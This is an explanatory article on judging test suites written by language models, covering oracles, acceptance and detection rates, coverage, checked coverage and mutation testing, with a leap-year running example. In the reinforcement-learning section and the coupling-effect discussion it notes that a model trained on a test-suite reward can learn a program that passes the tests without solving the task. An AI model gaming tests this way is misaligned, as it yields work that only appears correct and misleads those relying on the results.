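# Measuring the Adequacy of Test Suites Written by Language Models

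## What a test suite does and the two ways it can be wrong

A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the output. Programmers write tests by hand, tools have generated them automatically for decades, and large language models now write many of them. Some of these tests stay in a codebase to catch later mistakes. Others are used to find bugs in new code, or to determine which answers earn reward while another model trains on programming problems. All these uses depend on good tests, and a set of tests can be wrong in at least two ways, by accepting a broken program or by rejecting a working one.

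The smallest common kind of test is the unit test, which exercises a single function or method. It consists of an input, a call that runs the function on that input, and an oracle, which specifies the expected result. For a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, the input might be 2024, the call is `is_leap(2024)`, and the oracle is an assertion that the answer equals `True`. Real tests often need setup as well. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), lists mock objects (stand-ins for other parts of a system), credentials and database state among the things a test may have to arrange first.

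Most of the difficulty in testing comes from the oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues describe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure for telling correct behaviour from incorrect. They point out that nearly four decades of work on generating inputs left open what the outputs should be. A machine can easily generate ten thousand years as inputs to `is_leap`, but somebody still has to know which of them are leap years.

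An oracle also checks only what its author thought to mention. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on training testers, describes a program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 4, but takes ten hours to do it. The output matches even though the program is broken, which the essay calls a miss. The essay also describes a test that expects a network printer to produce a page within a minute. If another computer sends a long document first, the page comes late and the test fails although the printer worked correctly, which is a false alarm. When the verdict concerns a whole program, a miss is called a false acceptance (a wrong program passes) and a false alarm is called a false rejection (a correct program fails).

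A test suite is a set of tests that run together, and a program passes the suite only if it passes every test. The suite is therefore a classifier that accepts or rejects programs. We can judge the suite by running it on programs already known to be correct or incorrect and counting how often its verdict is right.

### Six programs and four suites

One example task is to decide whether a given year in the Gregorian calendar is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years, but 2023 and 1900 are not. Suppose the specification gives these rules but doesn't mention year 0. The usual BC/AD numbering has no year 0, since 1 BC is followed by AD 1, but astronomers and the ISO 8601 date standard use one. A programmer could therefore defend either returning an answer for year 0 or rejecting it as invalid.

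Here are two correct programs and four wrong ones. The sign `%` gives the remainder of a division.

```python
# P (correct)
if y % 400 == 0: return True
if y % 100 == 0: return False
return y % 4 == 0

# Q (correct): same as P, but raises an error for year 0 and below

# W1 (wrong): ignores centuries
return y % 4 == 0

# W2 (wrong): ignores the exception for 400
return y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0

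# W3 (wrong)
return y % 2 == 0

# W4 (wrong)
return True
```

And four suites to judge them with:

- Suite A calls the function on 2000, 1900 and 2024 and asserts nothing.
- Suite B asserts that 2024 gives `True` and 2023 gives `False`.
- Suite C contains both tests of B, and also asserts that 1900 gives `False` and 2000 gives `True`.
- Suite D contains everything in C, and also demands an error on year 0.

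| Suite | P | Q | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0/4 | 2/2 |
| B | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 1/4 | 2/2 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 4/4 | 2/2 |
| D | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 4/4 | 1/2 |

Suite A has excellent inputs but no assertions. The call on 1900 makes W1, W3 and W4 return `True` where a correct program returns `False`, and the call on 2000 makes W2 return the wrong answer. In the terms of *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program behaves differently from the correct one on that test, and it *detects* the fault only if the oracle also flags the difference. Suite A triggers all four faults and detects none. It also executes every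 line of P, so its coverage (the share of a program's code that the tests run) is 100%. Suite A could catch only a crash, which fails a test even without an assertion. Testers call this the implicit oracle.

Suite B is what somebody might write in a hurry. Both of its assertions are true, and three wrong programs get past them anyway.

Suite C makes no mistakes on these six programs, but it can make mistakes on others. A function that returns `True` for 2000 and 2024 and `False` for every other year would pass C, even though it is wrong about 1996.

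Suite D has the other kind of error. Its extra test checks for something the specification doesn't require, and P fails it. C and D are identical on wrong programs, while A, B and C are identical on correct programs, where no suite could do better. Each of the last two columns of the table therefore shows a difference between suites that the other column doesn't.

Because a program must pass every test, adding a test can only shrink the set of programs that a suite accepts, so it can never lower detection or raise acceptance. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, observe that new test cases cannot reduce a suite's coverage or its ability to reveal faults, and they conclude that additions can only improve it. They are right about coverage and faults, but an added test can still make a suite worse, as it does in D, which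 is C plus one test. Liang and colleagues note that one invalid assertion can make an otherwise useful suite reject a correct implementation. Longer suites are more likely to contain one. If each of twenty tests had an independent 2 percent chance of an invalid assertion, about a third of such suites would contain at least one.

### Acceptance rate, detection rate and the word "positive"

The last two columns of the table are rates over a program pool, the collection of programs on which somebody scores the suite:

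$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{correct programs that pass the suite}}{\text{all correct programs in the pool}}$$

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{wrong programs that fail the suite}}{\text{all wrong programs in the pool}}$$

*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, scores its suites this way, calling acceptance the "true positive rate" and detection the "true negative rate". Its suites reached 100 percent on both rates against more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones for each problem. The team thought a perfect detection rate might not mean much for problems with fewer than 50 incorrect solutions, so they had experienced problem-setters audit those tests by hand. Liang and colleagues propose the same two measurements, except that they report the share of correct programs a suite rejects instead of the share it accepts.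 They add that the labels "correct" and "faulty" must themselves be trustworthy.

Some work reports precision where one might expect the detection rate. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, a method for generating tests for contest problems, define precision as the share of truly correct programs among those that pass. Their other measure, recall, is the acceptance rate under another name. Precision is useful to anyone who has to rely on a "pass", but it depends on the mix of programs as well as on the tests. With *C* correct and *W* wrong programs in the pool, acceptance rate *a* and detection rate *d*,

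$$\text{precision} = \frac{aC}{aC + (1-d)W}$$

Suite B accepts five of the six leap-year programs, and two of the five are correct, so its precision is 40 percent. If the pool held ten copies of each wrong program, the precision would drop to 2 in 32, about 6 percent, even though the suite and both of its rates would be unchanged. In the results of He and colleagues, the precision of their tests on programs written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was 95 percent for the easiest problems and 56 percent for the hardest. Some of that drop may have the same cause, because the model presumably writes fewer correct programs when the problem is hard.

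The names are a worse trap than the formulas. In *AetherCode* and in the work of He and colleagues, a "positive" is a program that passes. Among people who test software for a living, a positive is usually a reported defect. The standard glossary of the ISTQB, a certification body for testers, appears in imbus' *false negative result*, and there a false negative is a result that misses a defect which is really present. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, likewise use "true positive" for a failing test that reveals a real bug. So the same phrase can stand for opposite mistakes:

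| What happens | If "positive" means a correct program | If "positive" means a defect found |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program passes | true positive | true negative |
| Wrong program fails | true negative | true positive |
| Wrong program passes (false acceptance) | false positive | false negative |
| Correct program fails (false rejection) | false negative | false positive |

A paper that reports few false positives may therefore mean either that its tests are strict or that they rarely raise a false alarm. Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. They call a real oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. They also say that no oracle can in general be both.

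### What people want generated tests for

How much each mistake costs depends on what the tests are for.

The traditional purpose of a test suite is to catch regressions, which are later changes that break something that now works. Harman and colleagues call tests written for this purpose hardening tests. Because these tests pass when they are created, the current program can serve as its own oracle. A tool runs the program, records what it does, and writes tests that assert the same behavior. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), classic generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop work this way and so assume that the code is correct.

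If the current code is W1, such a tool will write a test asserting that 1900 is a leap year. The test passes on W1 but fails on P and Q, so it will fail when somebody fixes the bug. Harman and colleagues call this the "Regression Only Trap" because a test that must pass on the current version cannot reveal a bug in that version. Language models can still fall into this trap even though they can read the documentation. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* cites a study in which tests generated from faulty code reproduced its faults, and fault detection fell from 25 percent to about 14 percent. It adds that the usual evaluation, which checks whether a test passes and covers the changed code, rewards such tests.

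Other tests are meant to expose a bug in the code at hand. Harman and colleagues call these catching tests, and the engineer wants them to fail. At Meta, Becker and colleagues generated tests for proposed code changes and looked for those that passed on the old version and failed on the new one. Such a failure may mean that the change broke something, or that the change worked as intended and the test is out of date. The team took 41 of these failures to the engineers responsible, who confirmed 8 as bugs, 4 of them serious enough to have caused severe failures in production.

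A result of 8 out of 41 was worthwhile in this setting because an engineer could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, although it would be poor for a classifier. False alarms are also hard to avoid when a model writes the oracle. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o often failed correct code because it made its comparisons too complicated, for instance by comparing whole objects that the test should not have compared.

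The newest job is to pay reward in training, where no engineer looks at the individual verdict. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. For programming, the score can come from a test suite. He and colleagues, for example, give a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. They train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), as does *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem, 16 of them in *DeepSeek-R1*, and compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

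$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Here *m* is the group's average reward, *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards, and *A*, called the advantage, sets the direction and strength of the push. If the six leap-year programs formed one group and suite C determined the reward, P and Q would each get an advantage of about +1.41, and the four wrong programs would each get about −0.71. If suite D determined the reward instead, P would get the same negative advantage as W4.

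A language model may also have helped write the suite used for this scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* describes making tests for 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The developers then ran known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and chose subsets of the remaining tests that exposed flaws in known incorrect submissions. The first step keeps the acceptance rate high and the second raises the detection rate, at least on the submissions the developers had.

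In these jobs, suites run on very different programs. A regression suite runs on later versions of one program, most of which are fine. A catching test runs on a single change, and a person is available to decide doubtful cases. A reward suite runs on many attempts by a model that keeps changing in response to the verdicts. Yet developers have roughly the same few measurements to choose from in every case: coverage, mutation score (the share of small, deliberately planted faults that a suite catches), detection rate and acceptance rate. Anyone who relies on generated tests has to determine which of these measurements is informative for which use.

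## Code coverage: what it counts and what it leaves out

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, is still the usual measure of tests that language models write. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of such tests. Fifteen reported coverage, and only four counted how many real bugs the tests caught.

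### Recording what ran

The Python interpreter can call a user-supplied function for each line it runs. Coverage.py, a coverage tool for Python, uses this to record the line numbers that run. It then looks up which lines could have run in a table inside the compiled program, and reports the ones that didn't. To measure branches, it records the line numbers of each pair of lines that run one after the other. If line 2 holds an `if` and line 3 holds its body, the pair (2, 4) shows that the condition was false at least once.

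Program P from the leap-year example has five statements: two `if`s and three `return`s. It has four branches, because each `if` condition can be true or false. Suite B tests 2024 and 2023. Neither is a century year, so both conditions are false each time and only the last `return` runs. Suite B therefore covers 3 of the 5 statements and 2 of the 4 branches.

| Suite | Statements of P | Branches of P | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
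|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/5 | 4/4 | 0/4 | 2/2 |
| B | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 2/2 |
| C | 5/5 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 2/2 |
| D | 5/5 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1/2 |

Suite A asserts nothing and ties with suite C at 100 percent. It also beats suite B, which at least catches W4.

Branch coverage is the stricter of the two counts. Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* gives the example of a function that sets `y = 10` if `x` is true and then returns `y`. One call with `x = 1` runs every line but does not test the case where `x` is false.

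Both figures depend on how somebody happened to write the program. The listing of P puts each `if` on the same line as its `return`, so a tool that counts lines finds only three, and suite B runs all of them. Here is the same rule again, as a single condition:

```python
if (y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0) or y % 400 == 0:
    return True
return False
```

Suite B now runs every statement and takes both branches. Its statement coverage has risen from 60 to 100 percent and its branch coverage from 50 to 100 percent, but it still accepts W1, W2 and W3. Tools also differ in what they count. Pynguin, a test generator for Python, counts four branches in a condition such as `x == y and y == z`, while Coverage.py counts two, according to *Coverage measurement* in Pynguin's documentation.

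Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) deals with long conditions like the one above by requiring tests to show that each part of the condition can change the outcome on its own. A tool therefore has to record the truth value of every part, not just which line ran next, and then look for pairs of runs that differ in only one part and in the result. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines MC/DC for aviation software, where the guidance requires it at the most critical level.

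| Year | Divisible by 4 | Not divisible by 100 | Divisible by 400 | Leap year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | true | true | false | true |
| 2023 | false | true | false | false |
| 1900 | true | false | false | false |
| 2000 | true | false | true | true |

The years 2024 and 2023 differ only in the first part of the condition, 2024 and 1900 only in the second, and 1900 and 2000 only in the third. The two years in each pair give different answers, so these four years, which are the inputs of suite C, achieve MC/DC. A condition with *n* inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, and trying every combination takes about 69 billion.

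### Executed but not checked

A test suite can satisfy any coverage criterion, however strict, without a single assertion. In *Checked coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2013) found an example in Jaxen, a Java library, where one test fed a list of paths to a parser and never checked the output. The test ran 83 percent of the parser's statements. No other test in the main suite ran that parser, so the suite would have passed even if the parser had returned wrong results, as long as nothing crashed.

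Checked coverage counts a statement only if it influenced a value that some assertion examined. A tool records a run of the tests and then works backwards from each assertion. It finds the statements that wrote the examined value, then the statements that produced the values those used, and so on. It also includes the conditions that determined whether any of these statements ran. The result is called a dynamic backward slice.

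$$\text{checked coverage} = \frac{\text{statements on a slice from some assertion}}{\text{all statements that could be on a slice}}$$

One of their examples is a method that returns the larger of two numbers and also counts how often it is called. A single test with one assertion puts four of the six statements on the slice. The test never runs one of the other two. It runs the other, which updates the counter, but the assertion doesn't check the counter. Checked coverage was 0 percent in the Jaxen case, and for suite A on program P it likewise drops from 100 percent to 0.

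In all seven open-source projects that Schuler and Zeller studied, checked coverage was lower than statement coverage. It was 63 percent against 97 for Jaxen as a whole, and 50 against 81 for the date library Joda-Time. The widest gap, 28 against 94 percent in XStream, came mostly from memory operations that the tool couldn't trace. When Schuler and Zeller deleted three quarters of the assertions at random, checked coverage fell by 36 percent on average, while statement coverage fell the least of the measures they compared.

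Checked coverage is still easy to satisfy with a weak assertion. In the parser case, asserting only that the result existed raised it from 0 to 65 percent. *Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) gives a small example. A method builds an XML element from a name and some content, and the test asserts that the output contains the closing tag. The line that inserts the content is on the slice because it contributes to the checked string, but the test still passes without it.

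*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) therefore does not use slices. Its tool, Veritas, forces each covered branch to go the other way and reruns the tests that reached it. On eleven Java projects with their developers' own tests, 18.2 percent of the covered branch outcomes could be reversed without any test failing. Of the methods with every branch covered, 33.2 percent had at least one such outcome. In `Option.toString`, a method that describes a command-line option, the tests covered all eight outcomes, but seven could be reversed without any test failing. The tests checked only that the text existed and began with the right words.

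Where Rahman and colleagues could compare the two methods, no test detected the reversal of 19 percent of the outcomes that slicing credited as checked. Not all of these gaps call for better assertions. Of 22 undetected reversals that the team examined, 11 needed a different input, 8 made no difference to the relevant result, only 2 produced a visible difference that the test did not check, and 1 was a measurement artifact.

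### Code that is not there

W1, which omits the century rule, consists of one statement: `return y % 4 == 0`. Any test covers it completely. Suite B scores 60 percent on the correct program P and 100 percent on W1. Leaving out the difficult cases raises the score even though the tests are the same, because W1 has no century-rule code for them to miss.

Hayhurst and colleagues want engineers to derive tests from the requirements rather than the code, because tests derived from the code cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented. They also warn of a natural tendency to take the program's actual output as the expected output.

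Language models also fall into the Regression Only Trap. Zhao and colleagues describe a bug in `StringUtils.equals`, a Java method that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java has several types of text object, and the buggy version lacked the code for comparing different types, so it reported that "abc" stored as one type was not equal to "abc" stored as another. When a model was given the correct version, it wrote a test asserting that the two were equal. When it was given the buggy version, it wrote a test with the same inputs but asserted that they were not equal. Those inputs expose the bug, but the test recorded the wrong answer as the right one. Coverage on buggy code correlated only weakly with finding the bug.

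### BlindSpotEval and ObligBench

A single percentage also doesn't show which cases the tests left out. For the Java statement `if (obj == null || obj.isEmpty())`, a test with an empty string and a test with a non-empty string together cover both branches of the `if`, but neither uses `null`, Java's value for "no object".

Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, set out to list such omissions. They built a benchmark, ObligBench, from real Java functions: 895 complex ones, in the top 5 percent on at least one of two measures of complexity, and 700 simple ones for comparison. Four models wrote tests for the complex functions: GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Each used four strategies:

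- writing the tests directly from the source code
- planning first and then writing
- planning, writing, and revising once after seeing which planted faults the tests had missed
- using Panta, an external tool that generates and repairs tests, with one round of repair

This gave 14,320 test files, of which 10.0 percent did not compile and another 9.7 percent failed when run. Panta also produced 1,073 placeholder files whose only assertion was that true is true. A few other files were unclassified, which left 72.1 percent usable. The losses differed widely between models. GPT-5.4 lost 13.4 percent of its files and Qwen3-Coder-30B lost 65.3 percent.

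In 623 of the failing files, an assertion did not match what the function returned. A coverage tool would still count the lines that ran before the assertion failed as covered. Shi and colleagues treat the original function as correct, so a test that exposed a real bug in it would also count as a failure.

They scored the usable files with a framework called BlindSpotEval, which has three measures. Boundary-value adequacy concerns the inputs. For each parameter, a program lists values that the tests ought to try: `null` for an object, an empty string or list, zero and a negative for a number, both values for a Boolean. If the function compares the parameter with a constant, values below, at and above that constant join the list. The score is the share of listed values that appear in the tests, averaged over the *k* parameters that have such a list:

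$$\text{boundary-value adequacy} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p=1}^{k}\frac{\text{listed values tried for parameter } p}{\text{all listed values for parameter } p}$$

The tests used Boolean values in over 93 percent of applicable cases, but `null` in only 34.8 percent, empty inputs in 38.8 percent and negative numbers in 23.8 percent. GPT-5.4's tests used `null` in 33 percent of cases when it was prompted to write them directly and in 66 percent when it was prompted to plan first. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3 percent of the arguments in the tests.

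Testing more boundary values does not always make a suite better. The list of boundary values comes from the parameter's type and the code, so it can include values for which the specification does not define any behavior. If Q is the function under test, suite D scores higher than suite C because it tests year 0, but that same test makes D reject the correct program P.

Control-flow adequacy measures whether the tests fail when a path through the function changes. The framework forces each condition to true and then to false, and gives half a point for each change that makes an assertion fail. It also removes statements that raise errors and empties `catch` blocks, which handle errors, and `default` blocks, which handle values that no other case covers. The score is the average over all these constructs, and a crash gets no points. Ordinary `if` conditions scored 0.448, `default` blocks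 0.312 and `catch` blocks 0.100. Testing a `catch` block requires triggering an error, which the models seldom did. Some of the low score may be harmless, since emptying a block that only writes to a log changes nothing that most tests would need to check.

Oracle strength is the share of deliberate changes to a function's behavior that an assertion catches, counting only code that the tests reached. The framework changes what the function returns, for instance by negating a Boolean or adding 1 to an integer, or changes the type of error it raises. The score averaged 0.842 for returned values and 0.625 for errors. The assertions were much weaker at checking the contents of objects. They caught only 53 of 163 cases in which the framework replaced the returned object with one of the right kind but with default contents.

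These generated tests usually resemble suite B more than suite A. They check the answers, but mostly for ordinary inputs. GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B also neglected negative and empty inputs for the 700 simple functions, so complexity can't fully explain the omissions. The comparison can't show whether the same is true of error handling, because the simple functions had no `catch` blocks to score.

### What coverage is good for

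Measuring coverage takes little time because it requires only a single run of the suite. Newer versions of Python reduce that time further by letting Coverage.py stop monitoring a line once it has run. Checked coverage, which relies on slicing, takes much longer, with a median of 273 seconds for a single Java class in the comparison by Maton and colleagues.

Coverage is also a one-way test, according to *Mind the Gap* (Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues, 2023), because low coverage is bad but high coverage doesn't establish that the tests are adequate. The study compared tests for the code that validates transactions in two cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin Core's tests covered 98.7 percent of its statements and Algorand's covered 90 percent, yet Algorand's tests caught 99.7 percent of planted faults and Bitcoin Core's caught about 76 percent.

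The most useful part of a coverage report is often the list of lines that never ran. No assertion can check the result of a line that didn't run, so those lines don't need a more demanding analysis. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend checking such gaps against the requirements to find out whether a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. If program P were written out over five lines, the list for suite B would contain `return True` and `return False`. Somebody who looked up the rules behind those two lines would add tests for 2000 and 1900, which would turn suite B into suite C.

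## Mutation score: planting small faults and counting those caught

Suites A and C both have 100 percent coverage, although A checks nothing. Mutation testing tells them apart by breaking the program on purpose. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Otherwise, the mutant survives.

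The changes come from a list of rules called mutation operators, such as "replace `==` with `!=`". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the suite on the original program and confirm that every test passes.
2. Apply the operators wherever they fit, with one change per mutant.
3. Run the suite on each mutant.
4. Count the kills.

The first step is to run the tests on the original program. If any test fails, the analysis cannot continue, because nobody can tell the planted faults from faults that were already there (*Cloud-Based Distributed Mutation Analysis*, 2016).

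### Six mutants of program P

Program P has three comparisons and two fixed return values. Changing each of them once gives five mutants, and a different change to the last comparison gives a sixth. The table lists the years that kill each mutant.

| Change to P | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y % 400 == 0` to `!=` | survives | 2023 | 2023, 1900, 2000 |
| `y % 100 == 0` to `!=` | survives | 2024 | 2024, 1900 |
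| `y % 4 == 0` to `!=` | survives | 2024, 2023 | 2024, 2023 |
| `return True` to `return False` | survives | never runs | 2000 |
| `return False` to `return True` | survives | never runs | 1900 |
| `y % 4 == 0` to `y % 4 <= 0` | survives | survives | survives |

No test can kill the sixth mutant. In Python, the remainder after dividing by 4 is always 0, 1, 2 or 3, even for negative years, so `<= 0` and `== 0` are true for exactly the same years. A mutant that behaves like the original on every input is called an equivalent mutant. (In Java, −1 `%` 4 is −1, so the same change would turn year −1 into a leap year and a test could catch it.)

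Three different fractions go by the name of mutation score:

$$\text{raw score} = \frac{\text{killed}}{\text{all mutants}} \qquad \text{score without equivalents} = \frac{\text{killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{killed}}{\text{mutants in code that the tests run}}$$

| Score | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0/6 | 3/6 | 5/6 |
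| Without equivalents | 0/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Normalized | 0/6 | 3/4 | 5/6 |

Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, give the first two formulas and call the second more accurate. But the second formula requires identifying the equivalent mutants, and *Sentinel* (2021) notes that people usually compute the score as if there were none.

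The normalized score measures how well the tests check the code they reach and leaves out the code they miss. Suite B gets 75 percent because the score doesn't count faults in the two `return` statements its tests never run. Adding bare calls on 1900 and 2000 to suite B would lower its normalized score to 3 out of 6, although the suite would still catch the same three faults.

Suite A lacks only assertions. If it checked the answers for its three years, it would kill all five killable mutants. Many real suites partly share this problem. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) found that adding assertions to existing tests could have killed 19 to 84 percent of the surviving mutants in the projects it examined.

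Suite D has no score on P, because P fails its test for year 0. It can be scored on Q, which begins with a check such as `if y <= 0: raise ValueError`. Changing that check to `y < 0` or `y > 0` gives two more mutants, for a total of eight. Suite D kills seven of them, all but the equivalent one. Suite C kills six, because it has no test for year 0. D therefore scores higher than C, even though D rejects a correct program. A mutation score is the share of machine-made wrong programs that a suite detects, so it doesn't count false rejections.

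The score also depends on the original program being correct. W1 consists of `return y % 4 == 0`, which ignores centuries. Suite B kills the only killable mutant of W1 from the list above, so it scores 100 percent when equivalent mutants are excluded. Suite C's test for 1900 exposes the bug, so the suite can't be scored until somebody deletes that test or changes its expected answer to the wrong one.

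### Why small changes might be enough

Mutation testing began as a way to argue that a program is correct. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) reason roughly as follows. Suppose a program passes all its tests, and every similar program that behaves differently fails at least one. If a correct program is among the similar ones, it passes every test, so it must behave exactly like the program under test, which is therefore correct too.

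This argument depends on the correct program being close to the one under test. That assumption is the competent programmer hypothesis, that people who understand the task write programs that are right or nearly right.

Even so, there are far too many similar programs to try. Mutation testing therefore tries only the simplest changes and relies on a second assumption, the coupling effect. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) describes it as the tendency of tests that uncover simple errors to also uncover much more complex ones.

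The leap-year programs show how this can work. No single operator turns P into W1, which lacks both of P's `if` statements and the `return`s inside them. But a suite must test a year like 1900 to kill the mutant that changes `return False` to `return True`, and W1 fails that test. The suite must also test a year like 2000 to kill the mutant that changes `return True` to `return False`, and W2 fails that one. Suite C kills all five killable mutants and rejects all four wrong programs.

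Coupling can also fail. If the 4 in the last line of P is changed to a 2, the program treats 2022 as a leap year but still passes suite C. A tool with an operator for changing numbers would create this mutant and lower C's score. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026), StrykerJS, a mutation tool for JavaScript, has no such operator. A score of 100 percent therefore means only that the suite caught every fault the tool's operators created.

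Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, which list combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions to take for each. Under certain assumptions, tests that rule out every change to a single entry also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions. One assumption is that no two combinations lead to the same actions. Budd and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails, and the tests eliminate all the mutants of one table but can't distinguish that table from a different one.

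For ordinary programs the evidence is empirical. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) finds that the coupling effect is well supported by several rigorous studies, but that the evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis is inconclusive. How closely mutants resemble real bugs is a separate question. The competent programmer hypothesis also assumes that people are trying to write the right program. Training a model to pass suite C could instead produce the function that returns `True` only for 2000 and 2024, which passes C but is nothing like P.

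### Equivalent and redundant mutants

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. Budd and colleagues point out that no method can always generate tests to kill every non-equivalent mutant, because such a method would also decide equivalence.

People can often tell whether a mutant is equivalent, but it takes time. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) inspected 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand, which took more than 160 hours, or about five minutes per mutant. They estimated that 2.97 percent of mutants were equivalent in the median project. Other estimates range from 4 to 39 percent, partly because studies use different mutation operators.

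Even a low rate of equivalent mutants is a problem, because they all survive. In an example from Kushigian and colleagues, 5 percent of all mutants are equivalent and the suite kills 80 percent. A quarter of the survivors are then equivalent, and examining them won't reveal any missing tests.

Simple rules can remove some equivalent mutants. One rule by Kushigian and colleagues uses the fact that a list's length is never negative, so `== 0` and `<= 0` mean the same thing there, much as they do in P. Ten such rules found 29 percent of the equivalent mutants in their hand-checked sample, while comparing optimized compiled code found 5 percent. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, tested language models on 3,302 Java and 1,088 C pairs of original and mutant code. Models fine-tuned for the task did better than both the older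 methods and models that were only prompted.

Redundant mutants also distort the score. Any year that kills the `return False` mutant of P, such as 1900, also kills both mutants with `!=` in the first or second comparison, so those two are redundant. Parsai and Demeyer (2017), in *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin*, call this relation subsumption. Without the two redundant mutants, P has three killable mutants and suite B kills one of them, so the suite's score drops from 60 to 33 percent. Parsai and Demeyer give the example of a short multiplication method with six killable mutants, only one of which is needed.

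### Crashes, timeouts and cost

Suite A can catch only crashes, so it kills none of P's mutants and only one of Q's eight. That mutant changes Q's check to `y > 0`, which makes the function raise an error for every modern year, so each of the suite's calls crashes.

*To Kill a Mutant* (2023) found that crashes like this contributed substantially to the test failures behind kills. Timeouts usually count as kills too. If a mutant turns `i++` into `i--`, a loop may count away from its limit and never finish. Stryker Mutator's *Mutant states and metrics*, the documentation for a family of mutation tools, counts such a mutant as detected because the tests would never complete. It excludes from the score mutants that don't compile or that break the program running the tests.

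These conventions are reasonable for measuring whether anybody would notice the fault, but less suitable for judging assertions. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023) used records of kills to locate bugs in programs. Kills by assertion were the most useful for ranking the faulty method near the top, and timeouts appeared to be the least useful. Reporting each kind of kill separately would show when a suite like A is getting credit for crashes.

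Running every test on every mutant takes a lot of computation. The 19 Java projects in the larger data set of Kushigian and colleagues have about 970,000 lines of code and produced 1.19 million mutants. Tools save time by running only the tests that reach the changed code and by stopping at the first failure. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study at Google, describes a system that shows developers only one mutant per line because evaluating all of them would take too much computation to be practical.

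### Mutants written by language models

A language model can write mutants too, and it can aim for a particular kind of bug. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH that does this for privacy faults in Meta's Android apps. It uses Llama 3.1 70B with three prompts:

- The first prompt contains a class, its existing tests and an earlier privacy bug, and asks for a version of the class with a similar bug. ACH keeps the result only if it compiles and passes all the existing tests.
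- The second prompt asks whether the mutant always behaves like the original.
- The third prompt asks for new tests that pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs them on both versions to make sure.

ACH started with 10,795 classes and obtained 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. A quarter of these were textually identical to the original. The model classified 4,660 as truly different, and ACH produced 571 new tests. Of these, 277 covered no new lines, so a tool that selected tests by line coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73 percent. However, of the tests they rated for relevance, they considered only 36 percent possibly or definitely about privacy.

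The team checked 381 mutants by hand to test how well the model recognized equivalent ones. With unsure answers counted as equivalent, the model was at first right about 79 percent of the mutants it flagged, but it found only 47 percent of the equivalent ones. In 93 cases, the model that wrote the mutant had added a comment announcing a bug without changing any code. Stripping such comments and discarding mutants identical to the original code before the model judged the rest raised the two figures to 95 and 96 percent. Foster and colleagues attribute these higher figures mostly to how easy the mutants were to judge.

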